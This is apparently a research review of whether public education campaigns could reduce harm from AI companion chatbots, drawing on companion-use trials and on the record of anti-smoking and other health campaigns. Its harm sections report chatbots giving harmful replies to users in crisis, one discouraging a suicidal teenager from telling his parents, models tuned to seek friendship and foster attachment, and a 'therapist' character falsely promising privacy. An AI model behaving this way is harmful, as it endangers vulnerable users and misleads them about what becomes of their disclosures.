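# Whether public education campaigns could reduce harm from AI companions: the evidence

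## What AI companions are, what harm they may do, and what a campaign could change

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products are built for this purpose. Replika gives each user an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. Other chatbots become companions because people use them that way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. This broad definition is more useful for judging campaigns, because a campaign aimed only at companion apps would miss most people who look for company from AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK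 adults in which most of those who sought company from AI used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

A public education campaign is an organized effort to change what many people know or do, through mass media, online media, schools or guides. A campaign about AI companions might include advertisements that discourage confiding in chatbots, leaflets for parents, or school lessons in AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them with judgment. Governments, charities and AI companies all propose such campaigns. Nobody appears to have measured how a large one affects behavior, so the case for them has to rest on campaigns against smoking, drunk driving and drugs, experiments that warn or teach people about chatbots, and studies of companion users. This section starts with the user studies because a campaign can only reduce a harm that exists and that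 its audience can do something about.

Critics allege six harms: emotional dependence on the chatbot, less time with other people, dangerous replies to users in crisis, sexual content for minors, reinforcement of delusions, and exposure of private chats. Researchers have run randomized trials on the first two. Evidence on the other four comes mostly from simulated tests, press investigations and court filings.

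### Dependence, loneliness and time with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They then compared the groups on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

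The assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. This does not prove that heavy use causes harm, because people who are already lonely or attached may talk to the chatbot more. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether moderate use is better or worse than none.

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested cause more directly by varying the chatbot's warmth. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking friendship. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendship-seeking versions raised "separation distress" (sadness when conversations ended) by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and participants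 who had them were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Over the same month, participants found these versions less and less engaging. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendship-seeking model instead of a cold one. The pattern is based on ratings and falls some way short of clinical addiction. The model's warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

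Experiments provide decent evidence that a companion's design can create attachment, but little evidence that a month of attachment leaves the average adult worse off. Longer studies lean toward harm, but they aren't randomized. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.14 to −0.17, depending on the measure of involvement), and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. The indirect association between chatbot involvement and well-being, through time with others, was tiny, at about −0.02. All three measures came from the second survey, so the order of events is unclear. For example, someone whose friends have moved away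 may turn to a chatbot afterwards.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months and finds signs of a link in both directions. On a one-question measure of emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict later connection. The analysis was exploratory. Harm may also depend on the user. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports lower well-being among users with few social ties who look to companions for emotional support.

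*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on campaigns. It randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Participants had to be willing to abstain for $40 a week, and software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person to the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 participants answered that last survey.

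Most participants used ChatGPT for work and information, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The result therefore applies more to AI in general than to companions. A person who depends on a companion for comfort might gain more from stopping, or might be miserable. This trial and the year-long Character.AI survey also share several authors, so much of the case that chatbots crowd out human company comes from one group of researchers.

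### What users may gain

Companions seem to do some people good, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes a seven-day study in which participants who sent a companion more messages reported larger falls in loneliness. Fang and colleagues saw heavier users do worse over four weeks, and neither team had assigned how much people used the chatbot, so neither pattern settles much. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The same summary covers a trial with a less flattering comparison: daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion. (The human pairs had met briefly face to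 face first, which may have helped.)

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall effect on social health, good or bad, among 183 people over 21 days. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), which draws on consultations with experts, argues that AI can help an anxious or isolated teenager rehearse a hard conversation or put a worry into words. The experts had more confidence in systems with a limited purpose than in ones that come to replace friends.

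If companions give lonely people a few weeks of relief and do most users little harm, a campaign telling everyone to stay away would prevent some of that relief along with the harm. The people it persuaded most easily might also be those whom companions help or harm least.

### Dangerous replies, sexual content and delusions

The most serious allegations concern deaths. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. A 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking with a chatbot that never directed him to his family or a professional, and a 16-year-old died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several lawsuits of this kind early in 2026, but the settlements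 don't establish whether its chatbots caused the harm.

Tests with invented users show that the dangerous replies are real and fairly common. In one that Zuromski and colleagues review, testers posed as a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm, and 44% of the chatbot's replies contained harmful content. Chatbots now handle an explicit statement of suicidal intent much better than they used to. They still do badly when the hints are indirect or spread over many messages, which is how teenagers tend to talk. Companion apps do worse than general assistants and seldom offer crisis resources unless the user asks. But almost all of these studies send the chatbot a single message that a researcher wrote, and none follows real young people to see what happens to them. How many deaths chatbots have contributed to, or prevented, is unknown. (All four authors work at Crisis Text Line, which runs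 a human texting service for people in crisis, so they have a professional interest in the comparison.)

There is good evidence that companies allowed sexual content for minors, but little evidence on its effects. Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal rules permitted "romantic or sensual" chats with children, and that xAI put a sexually explicit companion into its Grok app while the iPhone version was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up. Character.AI faced similar allegations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in 2025.

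Reinforced delusions have the weakest evidence of the six, largely case reports and press accounts of people whose false beliefs grew during long conversations with an agreeable chatbot. These cannot show how often this happens, or whether the person would have become ill anyway. The nearest experimental finding is milder. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendship-seeking model raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100, though most participants still thought it was not.

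### Private chats and the sale of Character.AI

People tell AI companions a great deal about themselves. Participants in the Kirk trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores for other signs of attachment. Even those who had the coldest models were fairly open. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 showed what can happen to such information.

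In mid-November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for its consumer app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use users' information. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that users' chats would be transferred without their further consent. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and noted that the data included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The judge let the bid stand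 as the opening offer on condition that Character.AI disclose who was financing it. The financier was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The auction took place on December 1 under Section 363, the part of US bankruptcy law that governs such sales. Character.AI announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the consumer platform (the brand, website, apps, AI models and some other assets) with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney separately won a non-exclusive, perpetual license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

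The buyer is getting a working service that includes its users' chats, and Character.AI insists that this differs from selling data to a data buyer. Existing users keep their characters and histories. The company also says that no accounts of under-18s, and none of the data attached to them, will go to Smirks and Pangs. That addresses the states' main complaint, though perhaps not fully, because they also objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors. The exclusion doesn't seem to cover someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. The court hears the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around December 31.

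The transfer has not happened, so it has not hurt any user. But the case shows that once the chats exist, neither a user's caution nor a company's promise protects them much. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a message from a Character.AI "therapist" to consumer-group testers: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In its *AI Weekly*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, quotes its own lawyer Calli Schroeder, who calls bankruptcy a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge."

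### Which harms a listener could avert

A campaign works by influencing the choices of the people who hear it. It can encourage them to use a companion less, avoid sharing secrets in the chat, take serious problems to a person, or set limits for their children. It cannot directly control what the model outputs or what the company does with data it already has. Each of the six harms depends partly on these choices and partly on the model or the company.

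| Alleged harm | What a user, parent or friend can do | What only the company, a court or a lawmaker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Use it less, take breaks | How warm and friendship-seeking the model is |
| Less time with people | Ask a person first, set hours | Features that prolong sessions |
| Dangerous replies in a crisis | Call a crisis line or tell someone; parents can watch for signs | Whether the model detects risk and how it replies |
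| Sexual content for minors | Parental controls, choice of app | Content rules and age checks |
| Reinforced delusions | Relatives can notice and step in | The model's readiness to agree |
| Exposure of private chats | Leave out names and secrets, delete old chats | Storage, resale and use of the data |

The remedies in the table's left-hand column are weakest in the most serious cases. Advice to seek human help has to reach people when their judgment is poor. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one. Someone with a delusion is even less likely to respond to such advice, so the table directs it to relatives. Advice about sharing secrets protects only future chats, and people find it easy to open up to AI companions.

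Dependence and the loss of human company look better suited to a campaign, because the remedy is an everyday choice that people can make while they are well. Even there, the companies that make companions have a strong influence. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more friendship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Campaigners would be asking people to hold back from products that companies were steadily making harder to resist.

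### From message to harm

For a campaign to reduce harm, five things have to happen to the same person:

1. The person sees or hears the message. Campaign researchers call this exposure, or dose: how many of the intended audience the messages reach, and how often.
2. The person believes it.
3. The person forms an intention to act on it.
4. The person acts.
5. The person suffers less harm as a result.

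A campaign can lose people at each step between seeing it and changing their behavior. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of companion users see a campaign, half of those believe it, 40% of the believers decide to cut down, and half of those who decide actually do. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 gives 6% of users who cut down. A survey could correctly find that half the viewers believed the advertisement, but that finding would be almost no help in estimating how many cut down. The real percentages could be much higher or lower, and some people skip steps. For example, a teenager whose parents set a time limit may cut down without believing the campaign.

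The last step, from less use to less harm, is the easiest to take for granted. The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues tested it under favorable conditions, using blocking software and an offer of payment instead of persuasion, and loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation. If 6% of users benefited that much and the rest did not benefit, average loneliness among all users would fall by 0.006 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small in a simple randomized comparison would take more than 400,000 people in each group. A campaign could still be worth its cost if it prevented a few deaths, but measuring average loneliness would not reveal whether it had.

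## How much health campaigns change behavior on average

A typical US health campaign changes the behavior of a few people in every hundred. One of the main estimates comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues, 2004), which averaged results from 48 US campaigns on subjects such as seat belts, smoking, drinking, dental care and cancer screening, with 168,362 respondents in all. It included only campaigns that used at least one mass medium across a whole community, and only studies that measured behavior. It excluded campaigns run within schools or workplaces, so its average is weak evidence about classroom lessons in AI literacy.

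The Communication Initiative's summary of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* gives the average change as about 8% of the population. In *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, an earlier conference abstract on 48 campaigns, Snyder and Hamilton (2000) reported an average correlation of r = 0.09. They interpreted this as roughly 9% more people doing the recommended behavior, but that interpretation holds only for some behaviors.

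### Turning r into people

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. In a campaign study, the two things are whether a person lived where the campaign ran (or saw it) and whether that person smokes or wears a seat belt, for example. Another measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. When the groups are the same size and the effect is small, d is about twice r. The drop in loneliness in the deactivation trial, for instance, had a d of 0.10, or an r of about 0.05.

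Neither number tells a planner how many people changed. For a behavior that people either do or don't do, and two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

change = 2r × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of people doing the behavior, averaged over the two groups. The formula follows from the definition of r, the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. If everyone in the campaign group is scored 1 and everyone else 0, the standard deviation of that score is ½. The standard deviation of the behavior is √(p(1 − p)), and the covariance is a quarter of the gap between the two groups' shares. Substituting these into the definition and solving for the gap gives the formula above.

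To illustrate with invented figures, suppose about 20% of companion users turn to a chatbot every time they feel low, and a campaign urges them not to. If the campaign's effect is r = 0.05, the change is 2 × 0.05 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. For example, the rate could be 22% in places without the campaign and 18% in places with it. Among a million companion users, 40,000 fewer would have the habit.

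The same r means fewer people when a behavior is rare. An r of 0.09 equals 9 percentage points only if about half the population does the thing in question; at 20% it equals 7. An r can also overstate a campaign's effect on rare behavior. If 2% of users did something, an r of 0.05 would imply a fall from 2.7% to 1.3%, and nothing in the averages suggests that ordinary campaigns cut a behavior in half. An r from seat belt or smoking campaigns is therefore not a sound basis for estimating effects on something as uncommon as confiding a suicide plan to a chatbot.

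The table gives the correlations that Snyder and colleagues found for each behavior. The last two columns apply the formula.

| Behavior | Average r | Change if half the people do it | Change if a fifth do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt | 0.15 | 15 points | 12 points |
| Oral health | 0.13 | 13 points | 10 points |
| Drinking less alcohol | 0.09 | 9 points | 7 points |
| Preventing heart disease | 0.05 | 5 points | 4 points |
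| Smoking | 0.05 | 5 points | 4 points |
| Screening for breast and cervical cancer | 0.04 | 4 points | 3 points |
| Sexual behavior | 0.04 | 4 points | 3 points |

### Reach and dose

Multiplying these changes by the share of people who see a campaign would usually be a mistake. Snyder and Hamilton describe comparisons between communities with and without a campaign, so the averages already include residents who never saw an advertisement. The Communication Initiative likewise counts 8% of 100,000 targeted adults as 8,000 people, without subtracting those the campaign did not reach.

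Suppose a campaign reaches half of a community and cuts heavy companion use by 4 percentage points overall. If only the people who saw it changed, heavy use fell by 8 points among them. The 4 points already account for reach, so halving them would count reach twice. A planner should adjust the figure only if the new campaign will reach a different share of people from the old ones. If it reached a quarter of the community, the overall fall would be nearer 2 points.

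Snyder and colleagues calculated effects from correlations between exposure and behavior, and exposure can mean living in the campaign area or remembering the advertisements. Where it means remembering them, the result compares viewers with non-viewers, so a planner has to account for how many people the campaign will reach. Such comparisons also tend to overstate a campaign's effect, because people who already want to quit smoking, for example, are more likely to notice an advertisement about quitting.

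Advertisers measure dose in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the audience reached times the average number of times the message reaches each person. Reaching 80% of companion users five times each gives 400 points, and so does reaching 40% of them ten times each. The points count opportunities to see an advertisement, so they can include people who were looking at their phones when it ran.

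It is unclear how much exposure a campaign needs to change behavior. Abioye, Hajifathalian and Danaei (2013), in *Do mass media campaigns improve physical activity?*, wanted to plot effect against dose for exercise campaigns, but most of the studies gave too little information on exposure. Snyder and Hamilton found larger effects where campaigns reached more people, and they thought typical reach was mediocre. The reviews disagree on duration. Stead, Angus and colleagues (2018), in *Mass Media for Public Health Messages*, a British review of reviews, concluded that longer or more intense campaigns do better. They cite a North American review that recommended at least six months on air to affect awareness and up to 24 months to affect behavior. Snyder and Hamilton found larger effects for campaigns that lasted a year or less, but campaign length was not randomly assigned, so the shorter campaigns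 may have had easier goals.

There is less dispute that the effects of campaigns tend to fade after they end. *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010), a review in *The Lancet*, found that gains in diet and exercise were hard to sustain and that the benefits of smoking campaigns declined once the advertising ended. The effects of a single burst of advertising about AI companions would probably fade too, while the products would continue to send users notifications.

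### Enforcement, and starting versus stopping

The largest differences in the pooled data depend on whether a campaign warned people that the authorities would enforce a law. Among studies that reported percentages, The Communication Initiative gives these average changes:

| Type of campaign | Average change in share of people doing the target behavior |
|---|---|
| With an enforcement message | 17% |
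| Starting a new behavior, no enforcement | 5% |
| Preventing a behavior, no enforcement | 3% |
| Stopping a behavior, no enforcement | 3% |

Snyder and colleagues first thought campaigns were much better at getting people to start a behavior than to stop one, but enforcement explained most of the difference. Getting people to stop an addictive behavior was especially hard.

Seat belts show what an enforcement campaign involves. Wakefield and colleagues describe North Carolina's Click It or Ticket program, under which belt use rose from 63% to 80%. That is 17 points, or an r of about 0.19. A version in Washington state took belt use from 83% to 95%. Drivers heard that the police would fine them, and the police did, so these figures measure publicity and policing together. (The work on drunk driving, which later goes further into the part played by police checks, has the same difficulty.)

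A campaign about AI companions could not use this method with adults, because talking to a chatbot for comfort is legal and police cannot check who does it. A government could fine companies for breaking rules on content or age checks, but telling users about those fines would not give them a reason to cut down. So the relevant average is the 3% to 5% for campaigns without enforcement, or the lower end of that range for people who already rely on a companion.

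### Why more people notice a campaign than act on it

*The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity* (den Braver, Garcia Bengoechea and colleagues, 2022) collected 22 reviews of exercise campaigns. The evidence was most consistent for awareness and mixed for exercise itself. In one of those reviews, by Cavill (2004), between 38% and 97% of the audience knew of the campaign. Only three of the seven studies that measured intentions to exercise found an increase, and 10 of the 15 campaigns produced no significant rise in activity. Where activity did rise, it rose in subgroups who were probably already motivated.

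Another of the 22 reviews, a 2016 meta-analysis by Anker and colleagues, covered 63 studies of health campaigns on many subjects. The average effect was r = 0.10 on knowledge, 0.05 on behavior, and 0.02 on people's confidence that they could make the change, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The knowledge and behavior figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. A blog post, *Does behaviour change communication work* (2014), cites similar results from Snyder's work on family planning, with effects of 0.11 on knowledge, 0.07 on attitudes and 0.05 on talking to one's spouse.

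Part of this decline comes from how researchers measure effects. Nobody has heard of a campaign before it starts, so awareness of it can only rise, whereas habit, money and other people have already shaped behavior. The rest of the decline comes from other influences at each step. For example, if a campaign raises knowledge by r = 0.10 and knowledge has a hypothetical effect of 0.3 on behavior, the campaign's effect on behavior through knowledge is 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03. The total effect can be larger if the campaign also works in other ways, such as changing what friends approve of or building support for a law.

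Knowledge helps people least when they can't act on it. Wakefield and colleagues report that suicide prevention campaigns in several countries improved attitudes about the causes and treatment of depression but did not change the rate of suicidal acts. Campaigns about heart attacks taught people the symptoms but produced no lasting reduction in deaths or in how long people took to get help. Both results give reason to doubt that a campaign telling people in crisis to call a helpline instead of a chatbot would change what they do. However, suicides are so rare that a campaign could prevent some without the effect showing up in an evaluation.

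### What makes an average campaign better or worse

Wakefield and colleagues concluded that campaigns work better for one-time or occasional behaviors, such as vaccination, than for daily habits. They also work better alongside a service, product or law that helps people follow the advice. Advertising for cervical screening, for example, had little or no effect where no organized screening service existed.

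The most impressive cases involve parents. When health authorities told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, sudden infant deaths fell by well over 50%. When news coverage linked aspirin use in children to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, both aspirin use and the disease dropped abruptly. Neither change had a control group, and doctors were also spreading the sleep advice. In both cases the information was new, the instruction was simple, and following it took parents almost no effort. That is encouraging for a message such as "switch on the parental controls", provided the controls work, but less so for "talk to your teenager about AI", which requires repeated, difficult conversations.

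Giving people a useful product along with the message also seems to help. Robinson, Tansil and colleagues, in *Mass Media Health Communication Campaigns Combined with Health-Related Product Distribution* (2014), reviewed 22 studies of campaigns that gave out free or cheap products such as condoms, bicycle helmets and nicotine patches. Where a study had a comparison group, they subtracted the change in that group from the change in the campaign group. For instance, if helmet use rose from 30% to 42% with a campaign and from 30% to 35% without one, the campaign's effect would be 7 points. The median rise in product use was 8.4 points, and the middle half of results ran from 2.7 to 14.5. The rise was 4 points for campaigns to promote condoms and 10 for those to help smokers quit. Product use is easier to achieve than the health benefit. For AI companions, the equivalent might be free blocking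 software or a texting line staffed by people.

Whether a campaign appears to work can also depend on how narrowly it defines its goal. Abioye and colleagues pooled nine studies of exercise campaigns, with 27,601 participants. People exposed to a campaign were 1.53 times as likely to walk enough (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.87), but only 1.02 times as likely to get enough exercise overall (0.91 to 1.14), which is no clear effect. The walking figure comes from three American campaigns, and Reger-Nash was the lead author of all three evaluations. The overall exercise figure comes from a mostly different set of campaigns, so the gap does not show that people replaced other exercise with walking. Still, an evaluator of a companion campaign should check for substitution, because visits to Character.AI could fall while the same users take the same conversations to ChatGPT.

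Reviews have found weaker effects on the hardest topics than Snyder's averages suggest. Stead and colleagues found moderate evidence in 36 reviews that campaigns reduce sitting and improve sexual health behavior such as condom use. The evidence on smoking was mixed, and the evidence on illegal drugs suggested no effect on behavior. They then reviewed 24 studies of alcohol campaigns and found little evidence that people drank less, whereas the older meta-analysis found an r of 0.09. Part of the difference may be that Stead and colleagues excluded drunk driving campaigns and campaigns on college campuses.

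Other policies may do more than campaigns. In *Proactive prevention*, Njuguna, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) sorted ways of preventing chronic disease by impact and ease. They rated mass media campaigns as easy but low-impact, and tobacco taxes and the removal of trans fats from food as easy and high-impact. These ratings are based on judgment rather than calculation. Removing trans fats protects people who never hear a health message, and limiting how far an AI companion may push for friendship could protect its users in the same way.

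### How far to trust the averages

Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, and Snyder and colleagues included only studies from refereed journals and scholarly books, so their average is probably somewhat too high. Abioye and colleagues tested for this problem and found signs of it in the studies on sedentary behavior. Without one weak study, the modest benefit in that group was no longer clear. They found no signs of the problem in the other two groups, but each had only three or four studies, so the tests could easily have missed it.

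Weak study designs may also make campaigns look more effective than they are. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* contrasts a review of child survival campaigns, in which 26 of 32 studies reported a change in behavior, with an unusually rigorous study in Burkina Faso that found little change after 20 months of heavy radio broadcasting. The article suggests entrenched local beliefs as the reason. That may be right, but stricter methods might also have found smaller effects in many of those 26 studies.

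Most exercise studies rely on what people say they do. Someone who has seen advertisements for walking for months may remember more walks, or overstate how much they walk to please the interviewer. Companion use should be easier to measure because the apps record it, but the companies that own the records have a stake in what the studies find.

Some reviews also cover the same campaigns. Wheeling Walks, a West Virginia campaign, appears in ten of the 22 reviews that den Braver and colleagues collected, although the overlap across all campaigns was only 6.8%. They rated 14 of the 22 reviews critically low in quality (a few were narrative reviews, which the rating tool marks down automatically). *Mixed evidence shows some impact of mass media campaigns promoting tobacco control*, a summary of work by Stead and colleagues published by NIHR, the British body that funded it, rates the certainty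 of the findings as low for all six topics.

Evaluations can also miss real effects, especially small ones. Detecting a fall from 22% to 18% takes about 1,600 people in each of two randomly chosen groups, and more when comparing whole towns. Snyder and Hamilton think this is why many evaluations find no effect. A campaign may work by slowing something that is getting worse. If companion use rose from 20% to 30% in places without a campaign and from 20% to 27% in places with one, surveying only the second group would make the campaign look like a failure.

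The averages also mix very different behaviors. Snyder and colleagues found that a campaign's topic explained more of the variation in results than any other feature they tested, so the overall r of 0.09 is a poor guide to any particular campaign. Stead and colleagues thought their studies were too dissimilar to average. Neither collection includes anything like a product that talks with its user and can argue back. For a campaign that asks adults to rely less on AI companions, with no enforcement and nothing to hand out, 3 points is a reasonable first guess at the short-term effect, assuming the campaign reaches as many people as the older ones did.

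## Anti-smoking campaigns: what worked and under what conditions

Researchers have studied anti-smoking campaigns more closely than most other campaigns. The pooled effects are modest, but three large US campaigns, "truth", Tips From Former Smokers and The Real Cost, have been evaluated better than most, and all three probably reduced smoking. Their evaluations are quasi-experiments, which compare places, times or levels of exposure that were not randomly assigned.

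### How researchers infer an effect from advertising dose

A national campaign leaves no unexposed population for comparison, but researchers can compare television markets that received different amounts of its advertising. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of teenagers smoke in each of two cities. Over two years a campaign delivers 2,000 gross rating points in the first city and 8,000 in the second, and smoking falls to 17% in the first and 14% in the second. National trends would lower smoking equally in both cities, so they can't explain the 3-point gap. If the 6,000 extra rating points caused it, each 1,000 rating points cut smoking by half a percentage point, and smoking would have fallen to 18% in both cities without advertising. The campaign would then account for 1 percentage point of the decline in the first city and 4 in the second.

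The comparison is valid only if the two cities did not differ in other ways that affect smoking. For example, the second city's state may have raised its cigarette tax in the same years. Evaluators adjust for prices, incomes and state spending on tobacco control, but they can't adjust for differences they haven't measured. Total exposure to a campaign can only rise over time, and youth smoking was falling for other reasons, so an analysis that ignored this trend would credit the advertisements with the whole decline.

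Evaluators can instead ask people how many advertisements they saw, though their answers are subject to recall bias. Rating points avoid that bias but don't record who was watching, which usually makes a real effect look smaller.

For first cigarettes, researchers follow the same teenagers for years and estimate the hazard, h, which is the chance that someone who has never smoked starts during a given period:

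log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b × dose + other factors

The term a depends on age, and e^b is the odds ratio for one extra unit of dose. For example, an odds ratio of 0.69 turns a 5% chance of starting to smoke into about 3.5%. The researchers then recalculate everyone's chance with the dose set to zero and multiply the difference by the number of young non-smokers in the country. The "number prevented" that campaigns advertise comes from this calculation, so any error in b affects it.

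### "truth"

In 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states, five territories and the District of Columbia reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the five largest US cigarette manufacturers. According to *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*, some of the settlement money created a nonprofit, the American Legacy Foundation (now Truth Initiative), to run a national program against youth smoking. The tobacco companies paid for the foundation's advertising but did not run it.

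The foundation used that freedom when it launched "truth" nationally in February 2000, modeling it on a Florida campaign of the same name. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department collection of program evaluations, describes a commercial in which young people pile 1,200 body bags outside a major tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco. Other advertisements used the industry's past statements. The advertisements avoided telling teenagers not to smoke, and the foundation marketed the campaign as a brand, much as Nike markets its shoes.

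The best-known evaluation, by Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), used an annual spring survey of about 50,000 American students. The researchers compared answers from 1997 to 2002 with the amount of "truth" advertising in each of 210 television markets. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who had smoked in the past month fell from 25.3% to 18.0%. The researchers' model estimated that the 2002 figure would have been 19.6% without the campaign. By that estimate, "truth" accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

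The timing supports a real effect. The campaign made little difference in spring 2000, a few months after its launch, but a clear difference by 2001. However, each survey questioned different students, and school programs or local laws could have spread at the same time. CrimeSolutions rates the campaign "Promising" and advises some caution about the results.

Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, dealt with the first of these weaknesses by following the same 8,904 young people from 1997 to 2004. They estimated that the campaign stopped about 450,000 adolescents from trying a cigarette. According to CrimeSolutions, an extra 10,000 rating points was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting. Among 20-year-olds who had not smoked before, 6.8% started, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign. Trying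 a cigarette is not the same as becoming a smoker, so the 450,000 can't be added to the 300,000.

A later study, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021), followed 7,502 people who had never smoked by their last year of school. The amount of "truth" and state advertising in their area at 18 made no detectable difference to whether they were smoking one or two years later. In one check that left out people with missing answers, the most heavily exposed quarter were more likely to start smoking, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

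Colston and colleagues suggest several reasons for their result: the effect may fade within a year or two, advertisements for schoolchildren may not suit 19-year-olds, and television ratings miss what young people see online. The earlier results mostly concern younger teenagers while the advertisements were running, so this one doesn't contradict them. But it makes it less likely that a campaign seen at school will protect people after they leave.

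### Tips From Former Smokers

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the Tips campaign in 2012 to persuade adults to quit smoking. *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026), a New York Times report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes some of the people in the advertisements. One man had a hole in his throat where his voice box had been. One woman said she wished she had never seen a cigarette, and viewers then read on a black screen that she had died two days later. The advertisements also directed viewers to 1-800-QUIT-NOW, a telephone line that offers free help.

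Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, analyzed surveys of 9,653 smokers from 2012 to 2018. They compared each person's attempts to quit over the previous three months with how much the campaign advertised on television in that person's market. An attempt meant stopping for at least a day in the hope of quitting for good. A typical 1,200 rating points of advertising per quarter raised the share of smokers who tried to quit by 3.9 percentage points, from about 32.5%. Across all smokers and all the months on air, that increase came to 16.4 million attempts.

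An estimated 1 million of the 16.4 million quit attempts credited to the campaign in the model lasted, or around one in sixteen. In the four years with suitable data, 7.2% of these attempts survived six months, and the researchers assumed from other studies that 15.3% of those people would relapse within the following year (16.4 million × 0.072 × 0.847). Based on the paper's figures, Tips led between 0.2% and 0.5% of US smokers to quit for good in each year. This share was large enough to matter because smoking kills so many of the people who continue.

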